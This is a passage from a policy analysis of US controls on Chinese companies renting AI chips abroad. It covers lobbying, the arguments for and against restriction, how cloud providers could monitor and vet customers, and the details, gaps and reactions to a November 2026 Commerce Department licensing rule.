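ITI's opposition alone would not explain how the two measures fared in September 2025. ITI objected more strongly to the GAIN AI Act, yet senators put that act in the manager's package for the defence bill. The McCormick-Wyden amendment, which ITI had partly praised, apparently did not get in. Cloud companies may have worked harder against the amendment in private.

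Lobbyists listed H.R. 2683 in every quarter from April to December 2025, and the House later passed it with 369 votes. The reported lobbying was not enough to stop the bill there, but this is limited evidence about the Senate. Opponents of a popular bill may let the House pass it and concentrate on the Senate, where blocking it is easier. Some of those lobbyists may also have wanted the bill to pass.

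The AP presents the surveillance-export bills of 2006 to 2013 as part of the same pattern. It reports that dozens of companies and several associations increased their lobbying against Smith's 2006 bill, and that companies argued they sold China the same computers, servers and routers as everyone else. This is stronger evidence of opposition than most of the cloud filings provide, because the companies' argument is known.

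But officials had doubts of their own about such controls. Eric Hirschhorn, who ran export controls under President Barack Obama, told the AP that they were an inefficient way to protect human rights. He asked whether the United States should stop selling computers to China because one in 10,000 might hold data about a dissident. Hirschhorn had previously represented a trade group that lobbied for technology exporters. This work may have shaped his view, or the group may have hired him because he already held it. The failure of five bills over seven years shows that such restrictions were hard to pass, but not that lobbying was the reason each time.

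### How strong a verb the evidence permits

It is safe to say that lobbying accompanied the failure of the cloud proposals. Lobbyists for technology companies and associations reported working on the proposals while Congress considered them, and the proposals did not become law.

It is plausible that lobbying contributed to the failure of the September 2025 amendment, the case with the best evidence. ITI criticised the proposal that month in a letter to the Senate's leaders and the heads of the relevant committees, and Wyden, who had offered the amendment, thought the industry's money mattered. But nobody has connected the letter to the decision to leave the amendment out, so it is safer to say that lobbying may have contributed. The evidence is weaker for H.R. 8152 in 2024, because there was little time left and ITI's filing does not include a position.

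It is too strong to say that lobbyists "defeated" any of the four attempts. That claim would require evidence that the proposal was on course to pass until lobbyists intervened, as the GAIN AI Act perhaps was after the Senate approved it.

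## The arguments for and against restricting rental

Industry groups lobbied Congress against restricting rental, and some of their arguments are good. Supporters of restriction start from the fact that a rented chip does the same calculations as an owned one. Opponents mostly warn of consequences such as lost customers and Chinese retaliation.

### What a renter gains

During the January 2026 debate in the U.S. Congress, Rep. Michael Baumgartner argued that if the government can prohibit exports of a critical technology, it should also be able to control remote access to it. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, calls this consistency the core rationale for restricting rental. The argument is hard to fault for training, because the Shanghai company's code runs just as fast on a server in Malaysia as on the same server at home. Renting does not suit autonomous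 weapons and real-time battlefield systems, which need chips on site.

But a customer can train a model abroad and run it at home. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would carry it to Shanghai in less than half an hour, and after that nobody can take it back. Opponents can reply that running a model also takes chips, and that a developer serving millions of people needs many of them. The need for chips limits Alibaba more than it would limit a military office with a few dozen users, which could probably run a model of this size on a single eight-chip server.

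Rented chips also seem to be better or easier to get than Chinese ones. Chinese customers have reserved foreign capacity for five to seven years, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get equally good chips at home. Zhejiang Lab, which planned to rent from AWS in 2024, wrote in its tender that Alibaba could not supply enough computing power, according to the Taipei Times. The lab did not say how it met its needs without AWS, so it may have found another supplier.

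On Zakaria's rough central estimates, Chinese manufacturers would have to more than double the stock of Chinese-made chips to replace the rented computing power.

Some customers rent too few chips to matter much. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. At the speeds assumed earlier, they would take about 16 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. This argument does not apply to a customer as large as ByteDance.

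Rental may earn money for Nvidia but hurt American AI developers such as OpenAI. If Chinese competitors use American chips to match these developers' models sooner and more cheaply, the developers could lose customers around the world.

### Revenue and Chinese alternatives

According to Tan's summary, Nvidia contends that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology. A developer that has spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips would have to rework much of it to run on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's best-known Chinese rival. A ban on rental would give the developer a reason to do that work and become a Huawei customer.

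The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, similarly argued against the AI Diffusion Rule, warning that controls could lead customers to "design out American technologies". It cited the overseas expansion of Alibaba and Huawei. This argument applies only in part to a restriction on Chinese renters. The rule limited chip sales to most of the world, including India and Poland, while a restriction on Chinese renters would still let Indian and Polish companies rent.

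Beijing has weakened the case for keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips. It has increasingly required Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips, Tan reports, and it responded coolly to Washington's offer of the H200. Rental may have slowed this shift but did not prevent it.

The argument is stronger for data-centre owners elsewhere. A Malaysian owner who has to vet customers because the chips are American might buy Chinese ones next time. Chinese suppliers have few chips to export now. But Tan cites a forecast that the South-East Asian market for data-centre space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so these owners' choices could matter a good deal once the shortage ends.

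It is less clear how much revenue American companies would lose. Tencent's deal was with a Japanese provider, and American companies earn money from such deals mainly by selling the chips. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it will sell the chips that would have gone to providers with Chinese customers to other buyers instead. The loss would be much larger if supply exceeded demand.

### Retaliation and bargaining power

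When the United States extended its export controls to Chinese majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, partly because of American tariffs. The two governments then suspended the measures for a year. China still controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American weapons makers depend, so the threat of retaliation is serious.

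Supporters think restricting rental would strengthen Washington's bargaining position. An offer to sell H200s is worth less to Beijing while Chinese companies can rent B200s. Tan adds that even an unused power to restrict rental could help American negotiators, which is a reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act but not necessarily to use it.

There is also a case for waiting. Tan argues that the government can restrict rental "only once", and that doing so early would give up future leverage for a small immediate gain. "Only once" seems too strong, because BIS can tighten and loosen its licensing policy, as it did with the H200. But any chip factories China builds in response will stay open after BIS starts granting licences again.

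### Watching customers and cutting them off

A seller cannot easily get a chip back from China, whereas a cloud provider can close an account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates closing accounts as "highly feasible" because providers control the hardware and already cut off customers for other reasons. Rental may also help American intelligence, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad.

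Both advantages depend heavily on who owns the data centre. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because Washington has less power to collect intelligence there. Indosat, for instance, had no general duty to tell the US government what INF Tech was doing. Closing an account also doesn't stop a customer from using a model it has already downloaded.

If the United States restricted only foreign data centres, Chinese companies might rent from American ones instead. Tan treats this as a reason to control both, but an intelligence agency might prefer Chinese companies to use American data centres, where it can watch them.

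### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, as banks do in fighting money laundering. Providers would keep records, check customers and refuse service to those who broke the rules. The proposal was about overseeing the most advanced AI in general, but many of the same methods would apply to Chinese renters.

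They based their account of what providers know on privacy policies and on interviews with large and small companies:

| Information | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Who is renting, if the details are true | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Very difficult or impossible |
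| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | To some extent, probably by working more slowly |
| Activity of individual chips and their memory (not all providers collect this) | The same, in more detail | To some extent, probably by working more slowly |
| Code, data and training settings | Much more about what the work is for | Providers normally cannot inspect these |

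A provider can use billing records to estimate how much computing a customer could have done. If the Shanghai company rents eight chips for three months, it can perform about 2.5 × 10²² operations at the speed assumed earlier. That is 4,000 times fewer than 10²⁶, so the provider can rule out a very large training run.

The purpose of the work is much harder to establish. A model for translating contracts and one for translating intercepted messages could need the same chips for the same time and produce similar readings. The provider cannot read the customer's encrypted files to tell which model it is.

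Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing" might eventually let customers use protected hardware to prove particular facts about their work, such as the type of training data, without revealing the rest. But it could not show what someone will do with the model years later.

### Testing the monitoring methods

Heim and colleagues cited earlier research in which software distinguished types of AI work with 95% accuracy. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer. They also warned that customers might disguise their work.

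Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could detect disguised AI training from routine chip readings. They took nine readings a second, including power use and temperature, from nine models of Nvidia chip during 1,404 runs. Nearly half of the training runs were designed to avoid detection. Without access to any code or data, the software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds new to the software, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

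The software also wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. The software would catch about 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 300 others, so about three out of four alerts would be false. A provider could avoid most false alerts by checking only customers who rent thousands of chips. But Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips together, so they have not shown how accurate the software is on clusters that large.

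Data-centre owners could also send false readings, because they control the software that takes them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead took readings from a sensor clamped around the power cables of one H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training from running finished models and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a developer who evaded detection would train more slowly.

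An outside inspector could use this method without trusting the data centre's owner, but would need access to the building and probably a permanent presence there. Not having to trust the owner could matter in South-East Asia, where an owner with a customer as large as ByteDance has little commercial reason to report that customer. Heim and colleagues had already warned that providers with close ties to an AI developer might collude with it, and the newer research suggests a partial remedy.

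### Identity checks and their costs

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would not reveal the customer's nationality. To learn that, a provider needs identity checks, which banks call "know your customer". The provider collects company documents and payment details, then tries to identify the beneficial owner, whoever ultimately controls the customer. BIS proposed a basic version for American providers in 2024, and FDD Action wants to make such checks compulsory. Heim and colleagues recommend the stricter checks that banks use for risky clients, but only for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model.

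Tan warns that shell companies can hide the real owner and that virtual private networks can hide the user's location. Hiding should be harder in a very large deal, since a provider has good reason to ask how an unknown company will pay for 30,000 chips. But Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, and officials have not publicly established who controls it.

Providers would bear most of the cost of restricting rental, because BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware. Latham & Watkins advises cloud companies to consider screening customers by location and logging who uses their systems. It also tells them and their customers to plan for losing access while BIS considers a licence application. Large providers can absorb these costs more easily than small ones.

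The checks would also affect privacy. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A foreign customer might reasonably worry about where its identity records would go. Limiting the checks to companies that rent thousands of chips would exempt nearly all individuals.

### Foreign governments and ordinary software

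Governments may object to American rules applying to data centres in their countries, especially if they lose business as a result. Heim and colleagues point out that the European Union's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy. As a compromise, they suggest that providers report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government could then share some of the information with Washington.

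They also describe a "club" of countries that would get the best chips in return for adopting common oversight standards. This could work while the United States and its partners control their supply. Malaysia might join but resent the terms, and it would have less reason to stay if Huawei's chips caught up.

Companies that sell ordinary cloud software have a different worry, because the House bill, H.R. 2683, covers much more than AI chips. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 advisory opinion with letting online software grow quickly, because providers did not have to treat each customer's use as a possible export. The bill would let BIS require licences for some of that use.

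The bill's supporters can answer that it would not impose any controls itself. That would satisfy someone who trusts future administrations to use the power sparingly. The Senate bill offers firmer assurance because its scope is narrower, but it might miss new ways of selling access to the same chips.

### Allowing rental under conditions

A government could choose a middle course between a ban and unrestricted rental by letting Chinese companies rent chips but supervising the largest customers. Heim and colleagues outline a scheme in which each provider would first list its clusters that are big enough to train a leading model. Customers renting one would have to prove their identity and declare what they were using it for. The provider would compare the declaration with its billing records and machine readings, and investigate any mismatch. It could also report large training runs to the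 government. Smaller customers would notice little difference.

Tan proposes strict identity checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and an audit when any renter passes a threshold of computing power. BIS would examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train leading models.

A customer could try to stay below a threshold by renting from several providers. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large model required chips in the same place, so a divided rental would be better suited to training several smaller models. Tan wrote two years later that developers can spread the training of a leading model over several data centres to hide its size. Providers could catch this by pooling their records, but they would have to share confidential customer information.

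Thresholds also go out of date. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that the TPP of some members' chips had nearly quadrupled in two years. At that rate, a TPP threshold equal to 1,000 chips today would equal about 250 new chips in two years, so BIS would have to keep raising it to avoid covering ever smaller clusters.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that in November 2026 BIS adopted a threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies, but exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The exemption spares some ordinary commercial work, but it depends on what the customer uses the chips for, which is the hardest thing for a provider to verify.

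### Facts and priorities

Better data could settle several of these disputes. The Semiconductor Industry Association wants any controls to reflect a "verifiable assessment" of whether foreign suppliers can match American chips in quality and quantity. Production figures and independent tests of Huawei's chips would show how soon a Malaysian data centre could switch to them. Nvidia's order book would show whether it could resell the chips that Chinese renters gave up.

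BIS could test identity checks by setting up shell companies and trying to rent large clusters through them. Researchers could try their monitoring methods on thousands of chips instead of eight. It would be harder to measure how much a restriction slowed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with the rented chips.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the effects of a restriction. If it would delay Chinese developers by a year, cost American companies $5 billion and cause a six-month shortage of magnets, someone who expects AI to decide the military balance might think it worthwhile, while someone more worried about trade or a break with Beijing might not. People could also still disagree about how much privacy a cloud customer should give up, and whether Washington should decide who may rent a computer in Malaysia.

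## What the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule does

Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States has needed a US licence before it can start renting large numbers of controlled AI chips to Chinese companies. BIS added this requirement to its existing controls on chip shipments and transfers, and now treats a large new rental to Chinese customers as a change in the chips' use. It still does not call rental an export.

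BIS announced the regulation on 16 November as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented. Commerce relied on ECRA to skip the usual notice, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Comments close on 19 January 2027, and BIS can then revise the rule or leave it unchanged.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), calls AI "super intelligence" because of a recent executive order, but it concerns the same kinds of chips as before. BIS says it worries that rented computing power could train and run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

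### The new licence for data centres

Section 744.24 of the EAR, the main provision, requires a company to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer controlled AI chips if it knows they will serve a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers computers containing the chips, along with related software and technology.

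"Chinese" is shorthand here, because the provision applies to any customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The data centre itself can be in a country such as Japan or Brazil, because section 744.24 applies based on where its customers are headquartered. Johnson described the new restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries, but BIS already restricted shipments there.

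"Knowledge" again includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking who owns them. The provision also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a reseller, as Shenzhen University did.

A foreign-made product normally falls outside the EAR if US-controlled parts make up a small enough share of its value. Exporters can't use that allowance here, so an American chip remains covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

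BIS will consider licence applications case by case, without presuming refusal. It still presumes refusal when a Chinese company wants to import B200s. A Japanese provider may therefore have a better chance of getting a licence to rent B200s to Tencent than Tencent would have of getting one to buy them.

### How many chips reach the threshold

The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, 15,832 before rounding. Nvidia advertises twice the speed this implies because it assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip, but BIS does not count that shortcut. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre passes the threshold with its 758th H100.

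| Equipment | TPP each | Number that passes 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 rack (72 Blackwell chips) | 2,880,000 | 5 |

Four GB200 racks have a total of 11.52 million TPP, and a fifth brings it to 14.4 million. The new threshold applies to the combined TPP of all the relevant chips, whereas the 21,000 TPP limit that the Bureau of Industry and Security set for H200 sales in January applied to a single chip.

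The large deals reported in the press are far above the threshold. At the B200's rating, INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia are about seven times the threshold, Tencent's 15,000 in Japan are 45 times, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 in Malaysia would be 108 times. Shenzhen University's $28,000 would have rented about eight H100s, or 1% of the threshold.

TPP measures how fast the chips can work, not how much work they do, so the threshold does not limit how long a company can rent them. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s for years. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would train the 100-billion-parameter model in about seven and a half months but would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold therefore allows a company to train a respectable commercial model, but not one of the largest.

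### Several customers or several sites

It is not entirely clear whether BIS will count each Chinese customer's chips separately or add them together. In the preamble, BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" with Chinese headquarters and in another to computing power for "companies". Suppose 100 Chinese companies each rent one server with eight H100s from the same data centre. Each has about 127,000 TPP, but together they have about 12.7 million, which is over the threshold. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests that BIS will add them together, and a cautious owner would assume so.

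The Shanghai company's rental of eight chips in Malaysia therefore probably needs no licence if the chips' owner has few other Chinese customers, but it might take the owner over the threshold if there are many.

BIS also adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance work and copy data between them so that they operate as one. An owner with 400 H100s for Chinese customers at each of two sites has about 6.3 million TPP at each. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the owner needs a licence.

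Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computers that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. Suppose Chinese customers rent 500 of the 5,000 H100s in a data centre. If those 500 run on their own network, the owner can say that it provides 7.9 million TPP. If the Chinese customers can use any of the 5,000 chips when they are idle, BIS might say that the owner provides 79 million.

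A customer could also divide a rental among unrelated owners. If the Shanghai company rented 700 H100s from each of three Malaysian firms, none of them would pass the threshold alone. Connecting the three clusters for one training job might make them linked data centres, but an owner with no reason to suspect the other rentals would lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. This is a serious weakness because, as Tan points out, developers can now spread the training of a leading model over several data centres.

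### Chips already abroad

The EAR already counted a change in an item's use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. BIS now applies this rule to rental. If a data centre received its chips for Malaysian customers and later starts providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, the owner or operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. The requirement applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

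That is a large change from the opinions of 2009 and 2014, in which BIS treated computing as a service outside the EAR. But Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the old position still applies, though more narrowly. For instance, a foreign customer can still use ordinary business software on someone else's server without that use counting as an export.

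Data centres already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.

BIS's threat to existing providers is oddly mild for a licence requirement, because acting without a licence is usually penalised as a violation. BIS may have doubted that it could call a rental that began before the rule a violation, since such a rental may involve no new shipment or change of use. The threat should still worry most owners, but it should worry an owner with one long Chinese contract and no plans to buy more chips less.

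Operators cannot safely rely on BIS's May 2026 assurance that they could keep using chips they already had. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) shows that the assurance meant only that operators did not have to stop "because of this guidance", which concerned sales to Chinese-owned companies. The November rule is a different requirement with its own deadline.

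BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that Chinese companies used remotely. If BIS means that ordinary commercial projects already needed a licence, Wiley's account of the old law contradicts it. BIS would have a better case against a supplier that knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use, which its 2025 policy statement covered. Until BIS or a court settles the matter, companies that signed large Chinese contracts before November can't be sure they are safe from enforcement.

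### Recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, which are among the largest known renters. TikTok and Alibaba's shopping sites both depend on recommendations. Suppose ByteDance rented 2,000 H100s and used 1,500 for recommendations. If BIS counted only the other 500, the data centre would stay below the threshold. ByteDance could later switch some of the 1,500 chips to training a language model, and the owner might not notice. A careful owner would want a contract that forbids such a switch and a way to check that ByteDance complies.

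### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires a licence to send controlled AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This part of the rule is mainly about smuggling, but it also lets BIS ask about Chinese customers before the chips are exported.

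Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement. According to Stan, the exemption depends on monthly reports. The exemption apparently does not extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would not need a licence to receive chips for its Malaysian customers, but would need one to receive chips for a large rental to ByteDance.

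| Situation | Is a US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian-owned data centre orders H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American-owned data centre in Malaysia does the same | No, if the reporting requirements are met |
| The American-owned data centre orders 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese company | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| A Malaysian-owned data centre starts renting 1,000 H100s it already has to a Chinese company | Yes, because the use has changed |
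| It rents eight H100s to a Chinese company and has no other Chinese customers | Probably not |
| A data centre in Virginia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Apparently not |

The last row shows the largest gap. BIS refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported, and BIS defines an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Malaysia might therefore try to rent some in the United States. The American provider would still need a licence if it knew that it was supporting certain weapons or military-intelligence work.

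The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Commerce also threatens import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

The rule also covers chip factories and the companies that package finished chips. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the factory can show otherwise, and the rule removes some of the ways to show this for chips whose designers are in countries where AI chips need a licence. This could make it harder for a Chinese company to have its own designs made abroad instead of renting Nvidia's chips.

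### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after saying it would not enforce the rule. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips and the control on the weights of the largest models. A Chinese company that has trained a model abroad can now download it without a licence for the weights, although BIS could attach conditions when it licenses a rental.

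BIS kept its claim to jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with US technology. It also restored older licence requirements for country groups that include much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

A Malaysian data-centre company now needs a licence to receive even one H100, so the new rule is stricter in this respect than the AI Diffusion Rule it replaced. The earlier rule would have let a company in most countries receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That is about 1,700 H100s.

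### Who wrote it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in the first sentence of *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, and the Treasury Department had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. BIS normally writes its own rules, though other departments often comment on them. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," according to Stan.

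Shortly before, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was finishing the rule and that it could help the department answer its critics. Both accounts could be true, since Treasury and the National Security Council may have taken over a draft that Commerce started, or Commerce may have done the last technical work on a text that the other two wrote.

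Treasury and Commerce were openly at odds that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), a copy of Tang's AP report, reports that Trump acknowledged the tension, saying, "I understand both sides of it," and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

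BIS may have made its statement on authorship to give Treasury the credit, or the blame if relations with Beijing suffered. Who drafted the rule probably doesn't affect its legal force, because BIS issued it under its own name and regulations. But it could affect licensing, because BIS officials must now decide individual cases under a policy that other departments designed.

### Reactions

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The committee claimed in the headline of its press release that the rule "closes" the loophole. The rule closes much of the loophole, but Chinese companies can still rent below the threshold, apparently rent in the United States, and use chips if BIS grants a licence.

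China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. It accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and of departing from an understanding between Trump and Xi (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the measures economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", or the use of American law to govern business elsewhere (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

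Global Times and Xinhua are Chinese state media, so they are good sources for Beijing's position. Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the threat came days before Trump was to meet Xi, when both governments had reason not to commit themselves.

Singapore's response was more careful. Two ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and US officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reported that the government also defended Singapore as a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, sought "trusted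 access" to chips for legitimate businesses, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026).

Garekar (2026) warned in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could "snuff out" South-East Asia's data-centre boom. American cloud companies seem unlikely to be hit that hard because they are exempt from the five-country requirement. Local owners are worse off because they need licences for all new controlled chips, and many had counted on Chinese customers who reserved capacity for years ahead. The effect will depend heavily on how quickly BIS handles applications.

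Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites are important matters for industry to raise in comments. For example, a cloud company might ask BIS to count only chips that a Chinese customer has rented, and to say what an owner must do to show that two sites are separate. BIS could make such changes before existing providers' February deadline, but it does not have to.

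### What the bill would add

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access, while the November rule controls the chips that make it possible. The table compares the rule with H.R. 2683, the version of the bill that the House passed in January 2026.

| | November 2026 rule | H.R. 2683 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 19 November 2026 | Passed by the House; not law |
| What needs a licence | Shipping or transferring chips, or changing their use | Remote access, once the Secretary finds a serious risk and BIS writes a rule |
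| Equipment | Controlled AI chips, computers containing them, and related software and technology | Anything under US jurisdiction |
| Customers | Companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a D:5 country | Any foreign person |
| Minimum size | More than 12,000,000 TPP | None in the bill; BIS could set one |
| Data centres in the United States | Apparently not covered | BIS could cover them |

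The rule has done more than H.R. 2683 would do by itself, since the bill would only give BIS a power to use later. But the bill would fill the gap for American data centres, because it would cover a foreign person's use of an item from another location even if the item has not moved. BIS could also use the bill to stop an old rental without arguing about whether the chips' use had changed.

H.R. 2683 would also remove most of the doubt about BIS's legal authority. Senator Dave McCormick has said that BIS has no authority to require a licence for remote access. BIS can reply that it requires one for the transfer of a chip, which ECRA plainly covers. That argument is strong when an exporter ships new chips to a data centre built for ByteDance. It is weaker when an owner accepts a new customer and no chips move, and weaker still for rentals that were already running in November.

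### How easily BIS could undo it

A later administration could repeal the rule by publishing another one. ECRA let BIS issue this rule without first asking for comments, and BIS could withdraw it just as quickly under the same law.

A recent example is the 2025 rule on majority-owned subsidiaries, also an interim final rule, which led China to restrict rare earth exports. BIS published it on 30 September, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, suspended it from 10 November, less than six weeks later.

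Beijing may hope for the same result now. In its statement, the Chinese Commerce Ministry asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation" before it mentioned countermeasures, and the United States can now offer concessions on the rental rule in return for magnets or other goods.

The administration could also weaken the rule without repealing or suspending it, because BIS reviews applications case by case and could approve most of them. BIS does not normally publish individual licence decisions, so outsiders might learn of the change only when the press reported a Chinese company's new cluster.
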